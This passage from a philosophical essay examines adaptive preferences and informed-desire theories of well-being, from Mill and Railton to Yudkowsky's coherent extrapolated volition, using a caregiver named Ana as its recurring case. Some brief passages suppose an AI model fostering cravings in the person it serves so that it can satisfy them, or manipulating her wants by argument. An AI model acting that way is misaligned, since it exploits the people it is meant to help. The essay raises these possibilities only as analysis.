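6. So the fact of adaptation does not explain what is wrong, even in the standard cases.

An example supports the fifth step. Two women stay in jobs that are ruining their health. One has no other offers and has stopped minding. The other has plenty of offers, but her parents taught her that suffering is noble. If staying is bad for the first woman because of what the job does to her, it is bad for the second for the same reason.

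*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* challenges the fourth step by describing an error people make when they adapt their preferences. Suppose a commuter wants a fuel-efficient car more than an elegant one because she drives a long way to work. She then finds she can't buy the efficient model and decides fuel efficiency was never very important. Her commute hasn't changed, so she has no new reason to care less about fuel. She has a good reason to stop trying to buy the car, but its unavailability doesn't affect how good it is or which of its qualities matter.

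Dorsey could reply that the commuter would make the same mistake if a charming salesman had talked her out of caring about fuel. In both cases, the problem is that an irrelevant fact has changed her judgement. This seems a good reply, but adaptation is still useful as a warning sign. An observer who knows that Ana had few options has a reason to check her beliefs about studying, but would still have to find a mistake, and might not find one.

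### Barnes on disability

Disability is a hard case for anyone who distrusts contentment. Most disabled people report a high quality of life, much higher than non-disabled people estimate, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026). Non-disabled people's estimates may be low partly because people are bad at predicting their own feelings. But some philosophers and psychologists instead doubt disabled people's reports, and think disabled people have talked themselves into liking what they can get.

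The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes rejects this suspicion in her book on physical disability, *The Minority Body*. She argues that being disabled is not in itself bad for a person, though it may be good or bad in combination with other things. She relies heavily on the testimony of the many disabled people who say they value being disabled.

A review of Barnes's *The Minority Body* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sets out her replies to the charge that disabled people's contentment is merely adaptive. Following Sen and Nussbaum, she defines an adaptive preference as one that people form because their options are limited and that favours something worse than they could otherwise have had. Limited options alone do not make contentment suspect, since men cannot give birth and nobody distrusts men who are content with their lives. The critic also has to show that a disabled life is worse. That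 is the question in dispute, so a critic who calls the contentment adaptive has assumed the answer. Barnes adds that disbelieving people because they belong to a stigmatised group does them an injustice. *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?* (Marsh 2019) quotes her observation that in the 1950s most people thought it common sense that being gay was less good than being straight.

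The reviewers agree with Barnes that critics cannot assume that the preferences are adaptive, since that is what they need to prove. But they worry that perhaps she may not assume the opposite either, in which case the testimony would count for neither side. The two assumptions are not quite equal, however, because people normally believe what someone says about her own life unless they have a reason to doubt it, and they need no theory of disability to do so. This ordinary trust has limits. A woman who has been blind from birth knows whether she enjoys her life, but she has not been able to find out whether she would have enjoyed it more with sight.

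Barnes's argument does not show that disabled people never have adaptive preferences. Stramondo (2021) argues in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability* that neither of the usual accounts, one based on autonomy and the other on well-being, supports a blanket claim that adaptation distorts disabled people's assessments of their lives. Particular people's assessments could still be distorted. A review, *Elizabeth Barnes, The Minority Body* (2018), objects that Barnes considers the harm of diagnosing adaptation wrongly but not the harm of never diagnosing it. If oppressed people do not recognise their own mistreatment, others may take their lack of complaint as evidence that nothing is wrong.

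*What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) offers an answer to that complaint without calling anyone irrational. It distinguishes preferences that are a poor guide to a person's well-being from those that are a poor guide to what justice entitles her to. Sen cited a 1944 survey of widows and widowers in India, taken after the Great Bengal Famine. Widows suffered more malnutrition, but only 2.5 per cent of them described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with 48.5 per cent of widowers. A widow who gave her food to her children may have judged her own interests correctly, if she cared more about them than about herself or expected them to look after her later, but her contentment would still be a bad reason to send doctors to the widowers first.

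### What disabled people report

Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 disabled people for *The disability paradox* (1999). Of those with serious disabilities, 54.3 per cent described their quality of life as good or excellent. This would surprise anyone who expects such lives to be miserable, although nearly half did not rate theirs so highly.

Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues studied a more extreme condition in *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome patients* (2011). People with locked-in syndrome are conscious but almost completely paralysed, and many communicate by blinking or moving their eyes. The researchers invited 168 members of a French patients' association, of whom 91 replied and 65 gave usable answers about their quality of life. These 65 rated their well-being on a scale from −5, the worst period of their lives, to +5,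 the best period before the syndrome. Forty-seven said they were happy, with a median rating of +3, and 18 said they were unhappy, with a median of −4. Those who had lived with the syndrome for longer tended to be happier. But more than half of those invited are missing from the results, and they may have been less happy than those who answered.

A single survey cannot show how people rated their well-being before they became disabled. In *Long-term disability is associated with lasting changes in subjective well-being* (2007), Richard Lucas therefore used German and British panel studies, which question the same people year after year. He followed 679 people in one panel for an average of about seven years before and seven years after they became disabled, and 272 people in the other for about three and a half years before and five after. Their ratings fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard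 deviations (a measure of how widely ratings usually vary) and recovered little afterwards.

These falls count against the suspicion that disabled people will say they are satisfied with anything, since their ratings should then have returned to the old level. They also count against the claim that disability makes no difference to how people rate their lives. Avram Hiller's 2023 literature review, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, similarly concludes that most studies find disabled people rate their well-being somewhat lower than others do, and much lower with certain disabilities, but that there is strong evidence that most of them lead good lives. Hiller also doubts that discrimination and other social barriers account for the whole difference.

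Averages can hide large differences between patients. The Encyclopedia describes two hypothetical life-saving treatments. One moderately restricts everyone's movement, while the other is harmless for 98 per cent of patients but leaves the rest paralysed and in severe pain. The average harm might be about the same. The French survey found a similar split, and an average of +3 and −4 would describe hardly anyone who took part. An assistant advising a newly paralysed man would do better to find out what distinguishes the two groups than to quote him the mean. The unhappy patients in the survey were more often anxious, or dissatisfied with their recreation and how much they could get out.

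### Three ways to read a high rating

Suppose a man rates his life eight out of ten before a spinal injury and eight again five years later. His life may be as good as it was, because he has learned new skills and found other things he enjoys. Or he may be using the scale differently. If he now compares himself with the patients he met in hospital, he may give an eight to a life he would once have called a five. Or he may use the scale as he did before but need less to be satisfied, because he has lowered his hopes.

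Only a change in how he uses the scale makes his rating inaccurate on every theory of well-being. Whether lowered hopes are a loss depends on the theory, so two people could agree on every fact about this man and still disagree about whether his eight means he is doing well. If he feels as much pleasure and as little pain as before, a hedonist will say he is doing as well as before. An actual-desire theorist will say so too if he gets as much of what he now wants. For an objective-list theorist, the answer depends on whether he still has friends, knowledge and achievements, which scaling down his goals does not supply.

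More data could narrow the possibilities. Bruno and colleagues' scale already partly guards against shifting comparisons, because each patient sets its top and bottom by periods in his own life, though his memory of those periods may change. Researchers can also ask the man to rate descriptions of other people's lives. If he rates them higher than he did before the injury, he is probably using the scale differently.

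Trade-off questions avoid the scale. A researcher might ask the injured man how many of his next ten years he would give up to spend the rest without the injury. If he would give up four, his rating of eight probably does not mean that he is doing as well as before. If he would give up none, that suggests he is not just using the numbers differently, but it doesn't show whether his life is good or he has lowered his hopes. He may also refuse because he fears dying sooner, or because he has rebuilt his life once and does not want to do it again.

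Knowing how he got back to eight helps distinguish a good life from lowered hopes. He might have found absorbing work, or he might have stopped expecting to work. Testimony from people who have lived both with and without paralysis can also help. A woman who recovers from a long paralysis no longer needs low expectations to protect her. Her looking back on those years as good is evidence that they were, while lowered hopes become the more likely explanation if she says she had forgotten how much she was missing. But she judges the past by what she cares about now, so her report should be compared with those of people who became paralyzed.

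Ana has looked after her father but has never worked as a nurse, so if she told the assistant that caring for him was an eight out of ten, her rating would not show how she would feel as a nurse. The closest she has come to nursing is the weeks she spent on her application, which she described as her best in a long time. Applying to a nursing school is not much like nursing, but she can at least compare those weeks with the years before them.

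## The view that a person's good is what they would want if fully informed

Ana has lived only one of the two lives open to her. Informed-desire theorists hold that her good depends on how she would compare them if she knew both, even if nobody can give her that knowledge. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) calls these theories the most influential form of subjectivism about well-being. Subjectivists think that wanting a thing in the right way makes it good for a person, rather than merely indicating that it was good for her anyway.

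### From competent judges to cognitive psychotherapy

Mill thought one pleasure could be better than another without being longer or stronger, and he proposed testing this by asking people who know both. If almost all of them decidedly prefer one, and not because they feel morally obliged to, it is the more desirable pleasure. Sobel traces the informed-desire tradition to this test of competent judges, because Mill let the preferences of well-acquainted people settle the ranking instead of choosing an end, such as pleasant sensation, in advance. But Mill's judges are mostly people other than the person whose good is in question. If nearly everyone who had both nursed for a living and cared for a parent at home preferred nursing, Ana might still be an exception.

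In *Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, Henry Sidgwick discusses people whose way of life changes their desires until they are as content as pigs, when they might have been something better. Their eventual contentment does not show that they lived well. Sidgwick therefore considers defining a man's good on the whole as what he himself would want now if he could accurately foresee the consequences of everything open to him and fully realise them in imagination. Imagining the consequences matters as much as foreseeing them. Ana knows that nurses work nights, but she may have no idea how a ward feels at four in the morning. Sidgwick thought the definition intelligible but very elaborate, and he did not settle on it. He believed that reason also directs people to pursue their own good, which no fact about hypothetical desires could explain.

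In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls applied Sidgwick's idea to whole plans of life. He held that a person's good depends on the plan she would choose with full "deliberative rationality", knowing the relevant facts and having carefully considered where each plan would lead. He distinguished this plan from the one that seems best to her given the information she has. If Ana withdraws after thinking as well as she can, and nursing would in fact have suited her, she has missed something good but has no reason to blame herself.

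Richard Brandt was more interested in what happens to particular desires when people confront them with facts. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he described a process he named cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at suitable moments. Nobody praises or blames her, or tells her what to value. For Brandt, a desire is rational if it would survive this process. He limited the information to what the science of the day and publicly available evidence support, so his ideal person knows much less than Sidgwick's.

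### Why Railton's idealized self gives advice

Peter Railton's version, from *Facts and Values* (1986), has become critics' standard target. Shemmer (2011) quotes it in full in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*. On Railton's account, a person's good is what she would want herself to want, or to pursue, if she contemplated her present situation while "fully and vividly informed" about herself and her circumstances. She would also have to be free of cognitive error and of lapses in instrumental rationality, which is the ability to choose effective means to one's ends.

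The phrase "want herself to want" fixes a problem with simpler versions of the view, on which a person's good is whatever her idealized self wants for itself. Shemmer imagines an uneducated labourer whose idealized self has learned mathematics and discovered the joy of proving difficult theorems. The idealized self would like a hard problem to work on, but the labourer would get nothing from it. Similarly, an idealized self who has tasted every wine might want an expensive one, while the actual person, with an untrained palate, would not enjoy it enough to justify the price.

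The simpler versions also leave out things that are good for a person because she is not ideal. A fully informed Ana would not want to attend the nursing school's open day, since she would have nothing to learn there, but the actual Ana might find it very useful. Railton avoids both problems by having the idealized self consider the actual self's situation, including her ignorance, and form a wish on her behalf. Philosophers call this the advice model. Railton's companion paper *Moral Realism* (1986) illustrates it with Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable and craves milk, unaware that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. An idealized Lonnie, who knew this, would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids.

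Sobel uses two cases to show why actual desires seem unreliable, and Railton's account handles both. In the first, a woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, but the marriage would not benefit her because they are incompatible and it would be unhappy. Her idealized self knows what twenty years with this man would be like, and would want her to call off the wedding. In the second, a person has no wish to eat pineapple but would benefit from trying it because he would love it. His idealized self knows how pineapple would taste to him, and would want him to try it.

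Railton can say all this without claiming that pineapple or a compatible husband is good for everybody. If someone would dislike pineapple even after tasting it, pineapple is not good for her. The account therefore appeals to people who find objective lists élitist but cannot accept that a person is always right about what would benefit her.

The account is incomplete, however, because it doesn't specify what the adviser should care about. Shemmer points out that a man may want his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, and this shows nothing about what is good for the neighbour. Similarly, an idealized Ana might admire sacrifice so much that she wanted the actual Ana to wear herself out, which would do the actual Ana no good. Railton could require the adviser to be benevolent, but being benevolent towards someone means aiming at her well-being, which is what he set out to define.

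### Whether actual desires are enough

Some desire theorists think the pineapple and marriage cases do not require an idealized self. Mark Murphy argued in 1999 that informed-desire theories face serious criticisms and that nobody has given an adequate reason to include improved information in the theory, so it would be better to leave it out. Heathwood (2005), in *Desire-Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, defends an actual-desire theory in detail and tries to show that it can explain how people come to want things that are bad for them.

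Heathwood counts only basic desires, which are desires for something for its own sake. If a person switches on a CD player to hear a band, hearing the band makes her better off, but switching on the player adds nothing. Every satisfied basic desire is good for her, and every frustrated one is bad for her, in proportion to its intensity. How well her life goes is the sum of these amounts. A desire counts as satisfied only while she still has it. If she wanted fame last year but becomes famous after she has stopped wanting it, she gains nothing.

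Heathwood's main example is a thirsty man who wants to drink from a river he doesn't know is polluted. Informed-desire theorists would say that this desire does not count, because the man would lose it if he knew. Heathwood counts it, but he also counts the desires that drinking would frustrate. To use invented numbers, suppose the man's desire to quench his thirst has an intensity of 6, and the illness would frustrate desires with a combined intensity of 30. His total is 6 minus 30, or −24, if he drinks and −6 if he stays thirsty. Drinking is therefore worse for him overall, even though it satisfies something he really wants.

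Heathwood also argues that the satisfaction itself is good. He compares only the first few minutes after each choice. In one version the man is still parched, while in the other he has had his drink and has not yet fallen ill. The second stretch of life is clearly better. A theory that excluded his desire as ill-informed would not count this benefit.

The same reasoning applies to the doomed marriage. While the woman wants to be married to this man, the marriage is good for her in one respect. But it will frustrate many of her other desires, and once she stops wanting it, it will no longer satisfy even that one, so she would be better off without it. In the pineapple case, Heathwood thinks that a sensation is pleasant because the person wants it as it occurs. Someone who would love pineapple would therefore want the taste while tasting it, and eating it would satisfy an actual desire, though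 not one he had beforehand. Donald Hubin, another defender of actual desires, would probably say that the person has wanted enjoyable tastes all along and did not realise that pineapple was one. Sobel concedes that Hubin's approach may fit people's judgements about such cases as well as the informed-desire theory does.

The two theories may therefore agree about these cases, but they use information differently. For Heathwood, the bride is mistaken about what will satisfy her, and correcting the mistake would not change what counts as good for her. For Railton, her good depends on what she would want for herself once she had corrected it. Railton also needs one person to know several lives from the inside, whereas Heathwood can work out how well each life goes separately and then compare the totals.

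On Heathwood's theory, Ana's wish to withdraw does not settle what is good for her. If nursing school would arouse strong new desires and satisfy them, she could be much better off going. An actual-desire theorist can therefore accept that Ana's wish has adapted and that acting on it would be bad for her, without calling the wish defective. The same reasoning would apply to a wish that her brother had planted. Heathwood discusses a man who buys a haircutting gadget because a late-night advertisement made him want it. Usually such a desire has vanished by the time the gadget arrives, so getting it does him no good, but a planted desire that lasted would count like any other.

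Manufactured desires, like those of Parfit's drug addict, create a problem here. An assistant designed to maximise Ana's satisfied desires could encourage cravings that it could easily satisfy. Informed-desire theorists can reply that an informed Ana who compared life with and without the cravings would probably not want to acquire them.

### Whether information would undo adaptation

If adapted preferences are a problem because people form them without knowing what else is possible, information should correct them. It does so when the preference depends on a false belief, such as the fox's belief that the grapes are sour.

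Brandt believed, based on psychological research into conditioning, that full information would also change some desires that do not depend on a current belief. People often come to want or dislike something because they associate it with reward or punishment, and the feeling can persist after the association has stopped being useful. If a person repeatedly pictures the thing as it is, without the reward or punishment, the feeling should weaken and may disappear. Brandt thought this was likely with attitudes people had absorbed from their family or culture without any experience of their own, and with those they had generalised from untypical cases. He also thought early deprivation could leave someone with an exaggerated need, as when a child who went without grows up unable to feel secure however much she has.

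Ana's reluctance could be of this kind. Suppose she associates studying with being laughed at. Each time she thought she was "never the studying type", she could recall the dosage error she caught, the weeks she enjoyed in the spring and the day her brother laughed. If her reluctance came only from the laughter, it might fade with enough repetition. Reading the old message once would not be a fair test, because Brandt expected the process to take time.

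Brandt accepted that some desires, especially those acquired very early, would survive any amount of exposure to facts, and he said that such desires are not irrational. His test would therefore protect a desire from criticism because the person's upbringing had instilled it so deeply.

Vividness can also destroy desires that had nothing wrong with them. If Ana spent an hour each evening picturing patients whom nurses had failed to save, she might well lose her wish to be a nurse, even if every scene were accurate. The facts she pictures would need to be balanced as well as true, and deciding what is balanced requires a view of which facts matter. An assistant that chooses which of Ana's old messages to show her faces the same difficulty.

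Superson (2005) argues in *Deformed Desires and Informed Desire Tests* that the usual tests fail for what she calls deformed desires, such as women's slavish desires. A woman can meet all the tests' conditions, such as full information and freedom from psychosis, and still have the desire. Friedman's obedient wife, for example, may know exactly how much she gives up for her husband, what other women do and where she got her ideas. But she doesn't believe that her own wishes matter as much as his, and it is doubtful whether any amount of factual information would convince her.

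Superson proposes adding a condition inspired by Kant to the tests, that the person appreciates that she has the same worth as everyone else. Such a person would find it irrational to adopt a deformed desire, because of the features that make it deformed. This probably gives the right result for the obedient wife. But the test now requires more than information, since the idealized self must hold a particular moral view. Sobel (2017), in *How to be a Subjectivist*, distinguishes procedural idealizations, such as making a person's preferences coherent or her forecasts accurate, from substantive ones, which require her to want things that are worth wanting whatever her own concerns are. He thinks only procedural idealizations are compatible with subjectivism. Superson might reply that appreciating equal worth is part of thinking clearly, since equal worth is not obviously an object of desire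 like money or knowledge. A subjectivist would still ask why someone who cares nothing for equality is mistaken about her own good.

Information could change what a person wanted without counting against her adapted life. Railton's idealized self has to consider the actual person's situation, which may include a lack of options and habits of thought that she cannot easily shed. An idealized Jayamma would see that the brick kiln underpays women. But if no better job existed, she might want the actual Jayamma to go on expecting little, since resentment would add to her burden. She would give different advice once a better job became available.

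### Enoch's objection to idealizing

Superson's addition puts a value into the definition of the ideal, which makes the informed-desire theory fit people's judgements better. David Enoch suspects that informed-desire theorists did something similar from the beginning. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), which Sobel summarises, he asks what reason a subjectivist could have to prefer idealized desires to actual ones.

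Enoch compares the usual reason to the reason for maintaining a watch. Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to charge the battery and clean the mechanism, because a watch in good condition is more likely to show the right time. This reason assumes that the right time does not depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, there would be no point in repairing it. Similarly, it makes sense to improve Ana's information if her desires are a way of detecting what is good for her. But subjectivists say that her desires make things good for her, and in that case it is unclear what improving them would achieve.

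This leaves subjectivists with a dilemma. They have a natural reason to rely on a person's actual desires, but Enoch thinks the results are hopeless, as with the doomed marriage. Idealized desires give better results, but the only good reason to idealize is that there is already a right answer to find, and a subjectivist cannot accept a right answer that is independent of the person's desires.

Enoch considers other reasons for idealizing and rejects most of them. He argues that plausible results don't justify it, because many theories could be adjusted to produce them. People also ordinarily try to learn about an option and imagine it before deciding whether it would be good for them. Enoch thinks this doesn't justify idealizing either, because they do it on the assumption that the option's value is already there to discover. He allows that subjectivists may be able to justify idealizing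 if they openly offer to revise the ordinary notion of value. Sobel considers this a large concession, since Brandt, Railton and others presented their theories in that spirit.

Sobel also doubts that anyone idealizes in order to get answers chosen in advance. Critics commonly complain that nobody could know much about what a fully informed person would want, and a theorist who wanted particular answers would be unlikely to pick a standard that is so hard to apply.

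His main reply is that information shows a person what an option is really like. He compares this with a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. To give her an accurate impression of each flavour, the testers might cleanse her palate between flavours, change the order and make sure she is equally hungry each time. They can design the test without knowing which flavour will win, and without supposing that one flavour is best for her whatever she thinks of it. The test lets her discover what eating each flavour is like for her, which is not a fact about value, and her liking then determines which flavour is her favourite.

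Sobel says that a desire formed without such an impression is in a sense for the option "as it is falsely imagined to be", rather than for the option itself. The bride wants to marry the man she thinks her sweetheart is. Sobel accepts that it still makes sense to say she wants to marry the real man. He claims only that her desire does not respond to what the man is actually like, and that a theory based on what people want should give more authority to desires that respond to their objects.

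Enoch also argues that a person's good must be connected to her as she actually is, and that this favours actual desires. Railton himself wrote that it would be an "intolerably alienated" conception of someone's good if it could fail to engage him in any way, at least if he were rational and aware. Sobel replies that people do not usually feel alienated from good things they did not know about. When visitors to a town ask locals where to eat, nobody thinks the preferences they would form on hearing the answer belong to somebody else. A parent who tells a child "try it, you might like it" is appealing to the child's own tastes.

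Enoch, in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, maintains that subjectivists have not escaped the problem. Sobel's reply shows that informed desires fit their objects better, but a critic can ask why that fit should matter if desires create value in the first place. The bride has a strong desire and is about to satisfy it as she understands it. Anyone who says this desire has less authority because it rests on a mistake is treating accuracy as important, which the watch analogy was meant to challenge. Sobel could answer that accuracy is part of wanting something at all. This is plausible if the bride has confused her sweetheart with a different sort of man, but less so if she knows him well and cannot imagine being bored.

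A comparison with colour may help the subjectivist. *Normative Reasons* argues that even if colours depend on how people respond to things, some responses can be better guides than others to a thing's colour. Under an orange street lamp, a blue car looks almost black. Someone who thinks that being blue is a matter of looking blue to people can still say that the car is blue, because it looks blue to them in daylight. The paper also argues that when people talk about reasons for action, they assume only that someone can be wrong about them, which does not require reasons to exist independently of anyone's responses. A critic could still ask why daylight is the right condition for seeing colours, and why full information is the right condition for wanting things.

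If Sobel's defence works, it supports a more modest idealization than Railton's. Ana would need an accurate sense of what nursing and staying at home would be like for her. She would not need to know chemistry, or the lives of people unlike her, except where they bore on that choice. Sobel notes that Bernard Williams asked only that people be free of false beliefs, and David Lewis only for fully accurate imagination. But Sobel also says that an idealization loses this justification to the extent that it cannot forecast accurately, and he has doubted whether one person could take in all the lives open to her.

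### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky made idealized wants a goal for AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), written for the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). He wanted to know what people should ask of an AI far more intelligent than they are. If its makers built in their own values, any mistakes in those values could become permanent. He proposed instead that the AI work out what humanity would want under better conditions and be guided by that.

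Yudkowsky starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. A friend who knows this and wants to help would give him box B. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was. This case needs no theory of idealized wants, since a defender of actual desires would also say that Fred wants the diamond and is mistaken about how to get it. Cases are harder when knowing more would change what a person wants for its own sake.

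Under the full proposal, the AI would estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. The estimate would also assume that they had "grown up farther together", influencing one another as they developed instead of only thinking alone. The AI would follow people's own wishes about how to carry out this extrapolation and how to interpret the result.

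Railton's idealized person has more information and makes no errors but otherwise keeps her character, while Yudkowsky's becomes more like the person she would like to be. If Ana wishes she were braver, the AI would ask what a braver Ana would want, which could matter more than any number of facts about the course. The obedient wife's case is harder for this view because she wishes to be even more obedient. Yudkowsky would have to hope that knowing more and growing up with other people would change that wish.

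Yudkowsky knew that an extrapolation could be unreliable and named three things for the AI to watch. *Spread* is how uncertain the AI is about what a person would come to want. *Muddle* is how far the person's extrapolated wishes conflict with one another. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Fred would agree at once if someone opened the boxes, so the distance is short. Another result might take years of education to understand, or might make no sense to the person at all. Ana's case shows why distance is important. She can judge the assistant's conclusion for herself if the assistant can explain it by showing her some old messages, but she would have only the assistant's word for a conclusion that only a much-changed Ana could appreciate.

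Going from one person to all of humanity requires a way of dealing with disagreement. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI act only where people's extrapolated wishes cohere, meaning that many people would strongly want the same thing and few would strongly oppose it. He wanted stopping something to require less agreement than bringing about a specific future. If, after extrapolation, some people wanted a world in which everyone studied and others wanted one in which families cared for their own, the AI would promote neither. Yudkowsky described the extrapolation as an initial process that could replace itself with something else, so the AI would not have to run the world for ever.

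This extension also changes the question from what is good for one person to what an AI should do. Railton's theory defines a person's good without requiring anyone else's agreement, but coherent extrapolated volition combines people's wishes, including their wishes about one another. If most of humanity, once idealized, wanted daughters to stay at home with their fathers, Ana's idealized wish to study could be overridden. Yudkowsky hoped that people who knew more and had grown up together would want to leave one another a good deal of freedom, but his proposal does not guarantee this.

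Philosophers who idealize each person's wants separately generally do not expect the results to match. Sobel doubts that the concerns of all possible people would converge on morality, even if they reasoned perfectly, because immorality seems mean and selfish but not necessarily incoherent. Jurjako (2026), in *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, prefers idealized to actual desires in a theory of reasons for action, and likewise does not assume that rational people with different desires would agree. Actual people have more in common than all possible reasoners do, so their extrapolated wishes may agree about many things. An AI following Yudkowsky's plan would have very little to do if those wishes rarely agreed.

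Yudkowsky soon considered the 2004 document outdated, and warned readers not to mistake it for a practical plan for building a safe AI. In a later article for Arbital, a website that explained technical ideas, he described the process as extending a person's present way of making decisions. He asked what she would decide if she knew more, understood herself better, had more self-control and had time to consider more arguments, as long as the arguments were not "hacking" her brain. With that qualification, he recognised that a clever enough argument could change what a person wants without giving her any reason to change it. An AI following his proposal would have to tell persuasion from manipulation before it could work out what she would want.

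In the same article, Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition only for a very advanced AI whose makers were extremely confident that they could give it complicated goals. He thought they should use their first such AI for a more limited task. He wrote more bluntly in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that an AI which reliably wanted what people would want on reflection was far out of reach for a first attempt. He thought the goal was too complicated to write out by hand or to teach without a second try.

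## Whether a fully informed self is possible and could speak for the actual person

Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could build an AI that reliably worked out people's idealized wants on the first attempt. Critics of Brandt and Railton had already raised a more basic doubt about whether the idea of a fully informed version of a person makes sense. If it doesn't, an AI can't work out what Ana's idealized self would want, however much computing power it has.

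### Living every life first

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the approach unworkable, though he defended idealizing against Enoch fifteen years later. He argued that nobody can judge certain lives without living them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. Ana could read everything nurses have written about their work and still not know how the work would feel to her after ten years. Her idealized self would therefore have to live each of the lives open to her before comparing them.

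Ana's idealized self might live her possible lives one after another and remember them all, but her memories would then affect every life after the first. Suppose she works as a nurse until she retires, then returns to that evening in August and stays at home instead. The actual Ana would wonder for years whether she could have passed the course, but her idealized self already knows she can, and may also know when her father will die. The idealized self might be bored or resentful where the actual Ana would be content, so she would not find out what staying at home is like for Ana.

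Sobel thought it more promising for her to forget each life before starting the next, then recover all the memories at the end. Each life would then feel to her as it would to Ana, but Sobel saw two problems with recovering the memories. First, remembering a life can be very different from living it, particularly for someone whose outlook has changed. After recovering her memories of forty years on hospital wards, she might find her contentment at home trivial, judging it by standards she did not have at the time. Second, the sudden return of so many lifetimes might drive her mad. A theorist could stipulate that she stays sane, but anyone resilient enough to withstand this might be too unlike Ana to set the standard for Ana's good.

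One reply is that people can say which of two ice creams they prefer without tasting both at once. Similarly, an idealized self could revisit two lives as often as she needed, forgetting the other each time, and would remember them far more accurately than most people remember last year's holiday. This is a good reply if the question is which life felt better, as it is for a hedonist. Anyone with accurate memories of both lives should agree about that, even if she is not Ana. But informed-desire theorists ask which life the idealized self would want for Ana, and two people with the same memories could want different things.

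Yudkowsky questioned whether having lived a life makes someone the right judge of it. He was commenting on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong about whether Sobel's objections apply to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). If Yudkowsky were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was an excellent idea, but he does not want an AI to treat that as a reason to give him any. He suggested that the idealized self should judge possible experiences by the person's current values, including how much she now cares about satisfying desires she would acquire later. This handles the heroin case, but Ana's current values may have adapted to nine years without the chance to study, so judging nursing by them could bring back the problem that full information was supposed to solve.

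Sobel also pointed out that people's outlooks change over time, so each person has many idealized selves. Ana's idealized self at twenty might advise her to leave home, while her idealized self at sixty might advise her to make the most of her father's last years. Choosing one of them seems arbitrary, and combining their advice requires a way to weigh one against the other. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes a person who will prefer being single if she marries and will prefer being married if she doesn't. To compare how strongly she would regret each choice, she would need a scale that both of her later selves shared.

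### A chooser who could appreciate anything

The philosopher Connie Rosati argued in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that a self who could fully appreciate every life would be unable to choose between them. Norlin's (1995) review explains the argument using Rosati's examples. Choosing peach ice cream over liquorice leaves a person's tastes unchanged, but a woman deciding whether to live in close sympathy with other people or stay stubbornly obtuse is also deciding which of her sensibilities to develop and which to suppress. She must be easily moved by other people's feelings to appreciate the sympathetic life from the inside, but must hardly notice them to appreciate the obtuse one. A self who could do both would be so changeable that she would have no character from which to prefer either life.

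Norlin is not convinced that such a self is impossible, because he thinks Rosati shows only that trying to imagine her leads to vexing problems. Even if the idealized self could appreciate the two lives in turn, as a defender might suggest, she would still need some character when she compared them. If she were sympathetic, she would probably find the obtuse life cold, and if she were obtuse, she might find the sympathetic life exhausting. Shemmer accepts the objection to Railton's theory as Railton states it, because comparing the lives properly would mean occupying conflicting points of view at the same time.

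Rosati also argued that the actual person may have no reason to listen to her idealized self, since a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. For example, a woman without empathy might freely tell her friends about their faults. Her idealized self must have empathy to understand how much this hurts them, and may therefore want her to stop. But the actual woman may not care about this wish. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate. That person need not order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of her who loves chocolate wants her to.

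This argument assumes that something can be good for a person in itself only if she is capable of caring about it. Sarch (2010) rejects that assumption and finds that none of Rosati's five arguments for it succeeds. If he is right, friendship based on sympathy might benefit the obtuse woman even though she could never care about it. An objective-list theorist can easily accept this, but it helps Railton less because he wanted a person's good to be something that could engage her.

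Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that becoming fully informed changes a person in beneficial ways, so her judgements keep their authority. If "beneficial" means that she understands more, the chocolate-hater can agree and still refuse the pie. If it means that the changes are good for her, Beaulieu needs a standard of her good before the idealized self has provided one.

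Rosati was unsure how far her objection went. According to Shemmer, she accepted that the idealized self need not be the same person in the ordinary sense, as long as that self addresses the concerns that made the actual person want a wider view. If Ana wants to know whether she would cope with the course, a version of her who has taken it is worth listening to, but a version who no longer cares about her father has less standing to advise her on whether to leave him.

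Shemmer tries to preserve this connection by limiting the idealized self to advice that the actual person could reasonably accept, because that person, or someone they have good reason to trust, could see the justification for it. A man about to drink petrol, thinking it is gin, has good reason to put it down, because someone could show him what is in the glass and he already wants to stay alive. But suppose he has eaten only chocolate ice cream, and his idealized self has discovered that vanilla is wonderful. Shemmer thinks the idealized self cannot justify to him the advice to try it unless vanilla serves something he already wants. Shemmer concludes that this is the only coherent version of Railton's theory but that it conflicts with ordinary ideas about well-being. This version would also seem to exclude Sobel's pineapple, one of the cases that made informed desires attractive.

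### Settling for less than full information

Norlin mainly replies that these objections apply only to theories that require full information, where the person must know everything there is to know about her options. A theorist could instead require that she know everything she can know. Rosati might accept such a theory, since she refers to "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person knows the available information and is free of emotional distress.

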